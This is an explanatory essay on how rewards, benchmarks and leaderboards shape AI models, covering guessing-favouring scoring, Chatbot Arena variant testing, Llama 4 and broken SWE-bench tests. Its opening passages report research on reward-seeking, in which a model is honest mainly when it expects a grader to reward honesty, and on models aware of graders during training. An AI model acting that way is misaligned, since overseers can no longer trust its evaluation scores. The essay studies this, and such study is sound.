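The preferences in the experiment are artificial. No real company's leadership demands double quotes on principle, and a model that ignores such a demand might still obey its developers on something that matters. The honesty tests partly address this objection, but their documents described situations much like those in the tests. The researchers also trained only one copy of the model for each setting. When they repeated one setting five times with a smaller model, the final rates differed by at most 4 points, but the five sets of documents largely overlapped.

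A more important limit is that the checkpoints came from a single run, had no safety training and were never released. In a discussion of *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a reader asked why the released o3 had scored lower than two of these checkpoints in a related test. The likely answer was that the released version had gone through safety training. In an earlier post quoted in the discussion, the researchers said that reasoning about rewards had increased again when they gave safety-trained models further capabilities training, though they had not studied this in depth. Safety training may therefore reduce the behaviour, but it isn't clear how long the reduction lasts if other training follows.

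Evidence from newer models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to do what it rewards, so the 5% figure does not measure reward-seeking. The two-copy method may also stop working as models improve, because a more capable model might recognise that its information about graders came from fake documents.

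### Responsibility beyond one feature

Whoever designed the Nerdy reward only had to make one optional personality more playful. But the reward also changed answers for people who had never selected that personality, in models that the designer may not have worked on. Testing only Nerdy answers would not have revealed this. The team would have had to test the same model without the Nerdy prompt, and the people who later chose rollouts as training examples would have needed to know which rewards had shaped them. OpenAI says that many small incentives shape a model's behaviour, which makes it difficult to hold one person responsible for the outcome. It is also a reason for a company to assign someone to check the combined effect of these incentives.

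These effects can last longer than developers plan for. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later ones, and notes that OpenAI writes its Model Spec for no more than three months ahead. The goblins were only a minor verbal tic, and nobody was trying to preserve them, but they lasted longer than three months, from GPT-5.1 in November to GPT-5.5 in April.

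Reward-seeking also makes a high honesty score hard to interpret for the people who approve a release, because the score could come from a model that is honest in general or from one that is honest when it expects a grader to reward honesty. If they had tested only the late o3 copy that had learned that graders reward honesty, they would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time, and it would have looked trustworthy. The other copy, made from the same checkpoint, would have kept it 13% of the time. Further training against dishonest answers might not help, because it could teach a reward-seeking model more about what graders reward without changing its tendency to follow them.

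Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking in checkpoints during training as well as in finished models. To see the gap widen, they needed o3 checkpoints from several stages of training and permission to fine-tune each one. Few people have that access, and a customer who can only send questions to the released model could not repeat the comparison.

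## Test scoring that rewards guessing

Few people can see the rewards a company uses in training, but anyone can look up how a public benchmark scores answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rule helps explain why language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

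"Why Language Models Hallucinate" defines a *hallucination* as a plausible falsehood. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a model's best answer has a chance p of being right. Under the usual rule, giving that answer earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, raises the expected score a little.

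Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors and stating the rule in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, an error costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t. The same reasoning produced the 1% threshold for pneumonia, where one kind of error was also worse than the other.

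At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula.) If a model is 60% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, compared with +0.6 under the usual rule. The table gives the expected score for answering at other levels of confidence. Abstaining always earns 0.

| Chance of being right | Usual rule | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
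|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Some AI researchers had used such penalties too, but mostly without telling the model. A mild hidden penalty favors models that guess more, while a harsh one favors models that decline to answer more often, so developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair. If the question states how confident the model should be before answering, a single model can adapt to each threshold and potentially score best at every one.

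### How ten benchmarks scored uncertainty

To see how widely benchmarks used the usual rule, Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential ones. Eight came from two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions.

| How the benchmark scores answers | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
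|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BBH | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Both of these methods | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Automatic checks of the output | IFEval, SWE-bench | None |
| Ten-point rubric | WildBench | Partial |

WildBench's rubric may favour guessing. It gives 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with flaws such as factual errors. An "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer that contains an invented fact. The main score on Humanity's Last Exam is accuracy alone, though the test also measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

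The survey describes the scoring rules as of mid-2025, and some benchmarks may have changed theirs since. It also covers the tests that attract the most attention, not a random sample. Other tests can give credit for "I don't know", which is often the correct answer on a bias test in HELM's safety leaderboard.

OpenAI's own SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, records whether a model attempted each question. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the company describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions as possible correctly with few wrong answers. A second post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives results for two of its models:

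| Model | Right | Wrong | No specific answer | Points per 100 questions at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

The last column applies the proposed penalty to OpenAI's figures. By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. A penalty of just over 0.04 points per error would reverse the order. Under the proposed penalty, both models score below 0, which is what a model would earn by answering "I don't know" to everything. The comparison is a little unfair, because their instructions didn't mention a penalty.

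### How a test affects training without being a reward

A benchmark can shape a model even if no training step uses its score. Suppose two training recipes produce models that each know the answers to half the questions on a test. The first model abstains on the other half and scores 50%. The second guesses, gets a fifth of those questions right, and scores 60%. A team that keeps the higher-scoring recipe gets a model that guesses and answers 40% of the questions wrong. If the test deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, the first model would score 50 points per 100 questions and the second would score −60.

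Teams make many such comparisons between datasets, rewards and checkpoints, and each can add a small preference for guessing. Benchmark scores similarly guided the choice of web text for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. Using right-or-wrong checks as rewards in reinforcement learning encourages guessing directly, because a guess sometimes earns a reward and "I don't know" never does.

This account is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it by selecting models under two scoring rules and comparing the results. They reprint charts in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pre-training, but less closely after reinforcement learning. An independent researcher, Moon (2026), found a similar change in four open model families in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The models' overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of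 9.3 percentage points between supervised fine-tuning and the next stage, preference training, while their accuracy hardly changed. Preference training uses preferences between answers instead of benchmark scores, so scoreboards are probably not the only source of overconfidence.

### Errors that begin in pre-training

Kalai and colleagues' explanation of how hallucinations originate doesn't depend on benchmarks. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help with the next person's. Cross-entropy loss still pushes the model to imitate its training text, and if that text usually states a date, the model will usually state one too.

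The researchers derive a lower limit on such errors by comparing writing with the easier task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. Apart from correction terms that are often small, a pre-trained model's rate of false statements is at least twice its error rate on that easier task. This gives a simple estimate for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document is accurate.

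The estimate applies to models whose probabilities match their training text. Later training can move a model away from that text and teach it to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucinations are inevitable. They prove their point with a program that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. A new scoring rule would stop favouring models that make up birthdays, although it wouldn't supply the missing dates.

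### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The proposed rule assumes that a model can estimate its chance of being right and compare it with t. Moon tested this assumption with short factual questions on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts used a version of the rule in which an abstention earns t points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. These scores differ from those in the proposed rule, but the break-even point is still t.

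At t = 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions, and all 12 scored worse than if they had always abstained. Moon then added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", and abstention rose to 91%. The models were responding to the wording and barely at all to the threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line in place and by 5.5 without it.

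Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed the models their own answers, told them the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46, but its abstention rate on ordinary questions rose by only 3.4 points when the threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.9.

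More capable models respond better to the threshold, but still imperfectly. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models in 2026, and that the models abstained more as the threshold t rose. At t = 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Moon also cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports the opposite error in Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 new prompts, and with 13 of them the model abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, where it should almost never answer.

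### Training models to abstain

Developers could train models to follow thresholds, though the results so far are mixed. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on questions that stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that was not in its training. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as intended, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon also asked for a reply of only a few words, this version answered 93%.

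Earlier experiments that Moon reviews also had mixed results. In one, a model's decisions were insensitive to the threshold in its prompt after reinforcement learning. In another, a method that rewarded abstention could produce a model that always abstained. Training a separate model for each penalty worked better when penalties were high, but a developer would then need several models.

A separate program can also apply the threshold outside the model, as was done with the penalties for errors in the best X-ray results. The program asks the model whether its answer is correct, uses questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and releases the answer only if that probability exceeds t. In Moon's test at t = 0.5, this method answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line, the model answered only 7%, got 82% of those right, and scored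 lower overall. However, the outside threshold needs suitable calibration questions. When Moon calibrated it on one trivia collection and applied it to another at t = 0.75, it did worse than always abstaining.

### Whether users want abstention

A more cautious model can be less useful. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from inventing answers but also made them decline 10% of the questions they could have answered. Someone looking for ideas may prefer a doubtful suggestion to none, while a nurse checking a dose may not. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it causes, which varies with the task and the user, but they use stated thresholds that may be somewhat arbitrary.

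They don't test which penalty users would choose. Thumbs-up data would be a poor way to find out, because a user who believes a false answer may well approve of it. A better study would tell people which answers were wrong, then ask whether they would have preferred the model to abstain.

People can also express doubt without saying "I don't know". "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, but a grader looking for an exact date would mark it wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers, clarifying questions and differences in how serious errors are.

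Penalties also magnify the effect of grading mistakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a valid answer can fail an automatic match because the list of accepted answers omits it. Under the usual rule, a model loses 1 point for that mistake. At t = 0.75 it loses 4, because it gets −3 instead of +1. A model could also learn to be careful only when a prompt mentions a penalty, and few users' questions mention one.

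### Who would have to change the rule

OpenAI argues that a few extra tests of uncertainty can't offset hundreds that reward guessing, so the main benchmarks have to change. That decision belongs largely to the people who write the benchmarks and those who run the leaderboards. A laboratory that reduces guessing before the benchmarks change may look worse. For example, if OpenAI had replaced o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini on a table that ranked models by SimpleQA accuracy, its score would have dropped by two percentage points, even though gpt-5-thinking-mini made nearly two-thirds fewer errors.

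Laboratories decide which results to publish, and Kalai and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI have both published scores from the same right-or-wrong tests. Either company could report errors and abstentions alongside accuracy without waiting for a leaderboard to do so. Each also chooses the score its teams use to compare checkpoints, and could penalise errors there even if every public leaderboard still counted only right answers.

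## Leaderboards that decide which model version is released

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so a test can't score the replies by counting right answers. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, instead asks visitors which of two answers they prefer. It began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observed that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores. Companies also use the site before a launch. They can submit several unreleased versions of a model under invented names, see how each scores, and release the one they prefer.

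### From votes to a ranking

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how one comparison, or "battle", works. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site chooses two models and shows their answers as Model A and Model B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by the site's founders Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, reported that the votes agreed well with expert raters' judgements.

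A plain win rate would favour models that faced weak opponents. The site therefore fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes together and converts them to a scale like the one used in chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400)).

A model that wins 60% of its battles gets a score of about 1270 if its opponents are rated 1200, and about 1070 if they are rated 1000. Small gaps in score mean little to a user, because a model that is 10 points ahead of another beats it only 51.4% of the time. A model that is 100 points ahead wins 64% of the time.

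### The Llama 4 submission

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that the score came from an unreleased "experimental chat version" that Meta had "optimized for conversationality". Meta disclosed this only in the fine print.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

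LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Meta replied that it experiments with "all types of custom variants", and The Verge notes that the submission didn't explicitly break the rules. Meta also denied a rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's account of the interview, *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. That fits what Meta had disclosed about the Arena version. It is also consistent with the denial, because a company can tune a version for a test without training on its questions.

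### How choosing the best score inflates it

Meta had tested many versions before the launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million battles involving 243 models. In battles collected between January and March 2025, they found 27 private variants from Meta, or 43 including the site's image leaderboard. Google had 10, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Companies could keep the scores of unreleased variants private. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

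Private testing can raise a published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose that 27 variants have the same true score, and that the site measures each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 10 points. Each error has about a 97.5% chance of being below 19.5 points, so the chance that all 27 are below it is 0.975²⁷, or about 50%. At least one variant therefore scores 19.5 points or more above its true level about half the time. On average, the top scorer is 20 points above its true level.

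| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 20.0 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points |

An error of 10 points is realistic for a model with roughly 1,200 votes. Singh and colleagues also ran the experiment on the site itself by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

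LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company that can choose which score to publish still benefits from the noise, unlike a company that submits only one version.

LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena pointed out that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports that estimate. With 3,000 votes, a score has an error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants should score about 14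 points too high, or somewhat less if some votes are ties.

New votes also shrink the excess. If a variant's score is 20 points too high after its first 1,200 votes and the variant then collects 2,000 unbiased votes, the excess falls to 7.5 points. This correction comes too late for the launch announcement, when a company advertises its score.

Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the best can improve the released model. Suppose that the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the errors still have one of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4, and the highest should be about 45 points above the average. About 36 of those points, or 80% (20² divided by 20² + 10²), reflect a better model, and the rest are luck. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best models is good. That is reasonable for the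 36 points, provided that the company's users want what Arena's voters want.

The two sides also disagree about whether the site treated companies equally. LMArena says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues say they learned only in late 2024, when they questioned the organisers, that some companies were testing several variants. Even if the policy is open to every company, it favours those that know about it and can afford to build 27 versions.

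### What companies gain from the data

Each battle also gives a company a prompt from a real user. Companies that run their own models get every prompt their models receive, while those whose models a third party hosts could request only 20% of the data from their battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7%.

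LMArena countered that open models' share was 40.9%, not 8.8%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' total to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the share and differ mainly on whether it is fair. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

To measure how much the data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on three mixtures of examples. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

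| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has no human voters and so can't show a gain on the live site. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with the site's, but that agreement may not hold for models trained on Arena data. The experiment shows that such training helps with prompts like Arena's, but it didn't measure the gain in votes. Some of the benefit may come from repetition, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month.

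### The rules since 2025

Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants each company could test, for example to three at a time. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither change. Companies may still test several anonymous variants and withdraw them, and Arena still shares the results and conversations privately with the company.

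Arena's other rules are stricter. If Arena tested a model before its release, it labels the score "preliminary" until the model has collected enough new votes. A company that wants a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. The company must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. These rules would have kept Meta's experimental version off the main ranking unless Meta had released it. Arena now publishes a list of the models it retires. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site listed only 47 as retired.

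The leaderboard remains active. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists new models and changes up to late October, on separate rankings for text, code, images and agents. Arena is now a company and depends on the co-operation of the developers it ranks. Arena's policy covers how it samples models and shares data but doesn't name the company's owners or funders.

### Length, formatting and style control

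Even a perfectly measured score would reflect what voters like, which depends on format as well as content. *From Lists to Emojis* finds that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favour formats such as lists, bold text, links and emojis. In that study, less than 1% of biased examples in the data was enough to produce a significant bias.

In August 2024 the site's organisers introduced *style control*, which estimates how the ranking would look if answers had similar length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains that they were trying to find out why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. They added four features to the statistical model: length, headers, bold text and lists. In simplified form,

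log-odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (style of A − style of B),

where c measures how much a style feature affects votes. The same two models meet many times with answers of different lengths, which lets the calculation separate the effect of length from the effect of the model.

Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, which gives it log-odds of 0.41, and its answers are usually longer. If the extra length accounts for 0.25 of that, 0.16 remains, so A would win only 54% of battles between answers of equal length, and its lead would fall from 70 points to 27. When The Decoder checked the ranking with style control on, Meta's experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth.

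A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, and style control then subtracts some real quality. Style control also corrects only for the features somebody has thought to include. LMArena later noticed that new models were becoming more emotionally expressive, and in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* it added emojis and positive or negative tone to those features. LMArena acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that positive answers may also tend to be better.

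Training a model to win votes magnifies slight preferences, just as training on raters' judgements does. If voters prefer answers with emojis to otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the exponential formula with β = 0.1 raises the share of answers with emojis from 10% to 45%. Testing many variants has a similar effect without any training on votes, because the team keeps whichever version happens to have the style voters like.

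Scale AI launched a competing leaderboard in September 2025. The company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. The leaderboard also has a potential conflict of interest, since Meta had bought a 49% stake in Scale AI that year.

### Coding tests and their hidden answers

Coding tests look more objective because a program either passes or fails. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a description of a problem from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks it to change the code. Hidden tests taken from the original programmers' fix check the result. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies widely used to report progress.

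In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%).** They required details the description never mentioned. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
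- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%).** They checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.
- **Other faults (5.1%).**

The 59.4% error rate applies only to problems that o3 often failed, not to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so there was little room left for scores to reflect improvement in coding ability.

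A model could still solve tasks with these faults if it had memorized the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible, in one case by recalling a parameter name from the software's release notes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions.

The benchmark's faulty problems could lead a company to release the wrong version. Suppose one version solves 400 of the 418 problems without known faults and none of the 82 faulty ones, for a score of 80%. A second solves only 385 of the 418 but has memorized enough to pass 31 of the faulty ones, for a score of 83.2%. A team that ranked the two by this benchmark would choose the second, even though it is worse at programming.

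### The replacement test

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test from Scale AI, as a replacement. The next day, a critic posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems. It found that many tests barely checked the requested feature, and that one required solutions to reproduce a bug in the original code.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion that July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The true figure could be higher, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

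Some of these faults lower a model's score, such as tests that require unstated details, and others raise it, such as tests that accept incomplete work. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the audit can't show how much of that rise was real. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

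OpenAI was auditing benchmarks on which its own models competed, and it had created one of them. It also chose the 138 Verified problems based on its own model's failures, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions but a poor way to find ones that accept wrong solutions. Still, OpenAI published examples that others can check, included evidence against its own model, and reversed its advice. The outside audit of SWE-bench Pro also makes it hard to dismiss the findings as a competitor's excuse.

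OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, since models can't learn the answers from the web, but secrecy makes other faults harder to find. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about the risks of evaluators that hide parts of their process, citing Chatbot Arena and Scale AI as examples. The critic who found the SWE-bench Pro test that required a bug could do so only because the benchmark's tasks were public.

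## Who made the choices, and who could have stopped them

Anyone can inspect a public benchmark, but outsiders seldom learn who inside a company chose a measure, who approved the resulting model or who objected. The table shows what is publicly known about the main cases. "Undisclosed" means the company has not publicly named a person or team. Companies rarely say who holds a veto, so most entries in the veto column are inferred from who controlled the system.

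| Case and measure | Who proposed it | Who approved it | Who held contrary evidence | Who could veto it | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk score: next year's spending | Optum, person undisclosed | Undisclosed | Optum and the hospital had the data, but there is no sign that either had checked | Optum, the health systems using the score, regulators | Black patients who missed extra care |
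| GPT-3's filter: resemblance to chosen reference text | OpenAI researchers | Undisclosed | Outside researchers, two years later | OpenAI | Writers whose pages it dropped; effect on users unknown |
| InstructGPT: rankings that put helpfulness first | OpenAI researchers | Undisclosed | The same researchers, who cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness | OpenAI | Users, to an unknown extent |
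| Facebook's feed: points for interaction | Facebook staff | Mark Zuckerberg, who announced it | Data scientists and the integrity team | Zuckerberg | People who saw more hostile or false posts |
| Meta AI: hearts | Meta researchers | Undisclosed | The same researchers, who measured a loss in helpfulness | Undisclosed | Users in the test groups |
| GPT-4o update: thumbs data | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Testers and the Model Behavior team | Undisclosed; Nick Turley oversaw the update | ChatGPT users |
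| Nerdy personality: playful style | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Users and a safety researcher, after launch | Undisclosed | Users who had never chosen it |
| Benchmarks: right answers only | Benchmark authors | Leaderboard operators and laboratories | Researchers who study uncertainty | No single body | Users given confident false answers |
| Llama 4 on Arena: visitors' votes | Meta, person undisclosed | Undisclosed | Meta, which knew that the tested and public versions differed | Meta, and the site's organisers | Developers who relied on the advertised score |

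Zuckerberg is the only person named in the approval column, although somebody approved the other measures too. The Facebook row is fuller than the others because Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents, so the gaps in the other rows mainly reflect what companies have kept private.

Six groups took part in these decisions. Company leaders and product designers decided what counted as success and what to launch. Data engineers chose the reference text and cut-offs for filters, and training researchers chose the rewards and their weights. Suppliers such as Scale AI provided the people or models that scored the answers. Evaluators, who either worked for the company or ran a public leaderboard, measured the results. Users supplied clicks, hearts and votes, usually without knowing how a company would count them.

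The groups that noticed a problem often had no power to act on it. Facebook's data scientists and OpenAI's testers raised doubts about a measure or a model, but other people made the decisions.

### The problem of many hands

Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, warned that computers were making it harder to hold anyone to account. One cause she identified was the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a system that nobody can easily say who is to blame when it causes harm. The event that triggers the harm may also be far from the decision behind it. A hospital patient missed out on extra care because a score was too low, and the score was too low because of another company's choice of target.

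*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, describes the four levels at which she saw the problem. A company may have nobody responsible for all the decisions about a product. Separate teams within the company build separate parts, often using code from elsewhere. The finished program may depend on other programs, and it runs on hardware that can also fail.

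Machine learning involves more people in these choices. One team may define the task and pass it to a second, which picks the type of model. Developers then train many versions and keep the one that scores best on their chosen metric, repeating the process until a version passes. A bias that enters with the data can grow when the team selects a model. Many companies also start from a model trained elsewhere, which many other people helped to make. In Huawei's grading experiment, for example, the proposed criteria came from other developers' models.

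Nissenbaum's other three barriers are treating "bugs" as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and companies claiming ownership of software while denying liability for it. Cooper and colleagues find new versions of the first two in machine learning. They imagine a model that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe every missed tumour as part of the expected 6%, and no one takes responsibility for the patient. UnitedHealth's defence of its risk score had a similar weakness, because accuracy across all patients didn't explain why a sick patient ranked too low.

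More recent work describes the same dilution. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists shared responsibility among the conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for an AI system. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to tell where the failure occurred or who can fix it.

Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think tracing such harms is a solvable technical problem. The goblin investigation supports them, because OpenAI traced a verbal habit through several models to a single reward. But the investigation relied on training records that only OpenAI had, and OpenAI did not publicly identify who had designed or approved the reward. Enni and Assent propose that developers write down the reason for each design choice as they make it. A later investigator could then tell whether a model failed because the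 plan was bad or because someone carried out a good plan badly.

### How a team settles on a target

Even complete records might not show that any one person chose the target. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how a team at a large US e-commerce and media company chose its target. The study draws on six months of fieldwork, with more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. One of the two researchers worked at the company as a data scientist in 2017.

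One of the company's businesses, which the researchers call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor or limited credit who wanted to buy a car. It sold these "leads" to dealers. A project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them, and the team had to decide what quality meant:

1. Some staff thought quality depended on a person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance.
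2. Dealers had different rules, so the task became matching each person with a dealer likely to approve them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved.
3. The team turned to credit scores. CarCorp had them for only about 10% of leads, and only as ranges, which differed between suppliers. The law barred it from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent.
4. Business analysts pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. This came from market analysis and, to some extent, word of mouth. It also spared the data scientist much of the work of reconciling the ranges, so the target became a score above 500.

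Each step had a practical reason, but the last target treats people differently from the earlier one. If a woman with a score of 480 applies and one dealer has often financed people like her, the matching version sends her to that dealer, while the threshold version drops her. The threshold isn't clearly less fair, though. If dealers have turned away good applicants out of prejudice, matching repeats those decisions, while the threshold may send them people they would have overlooked.

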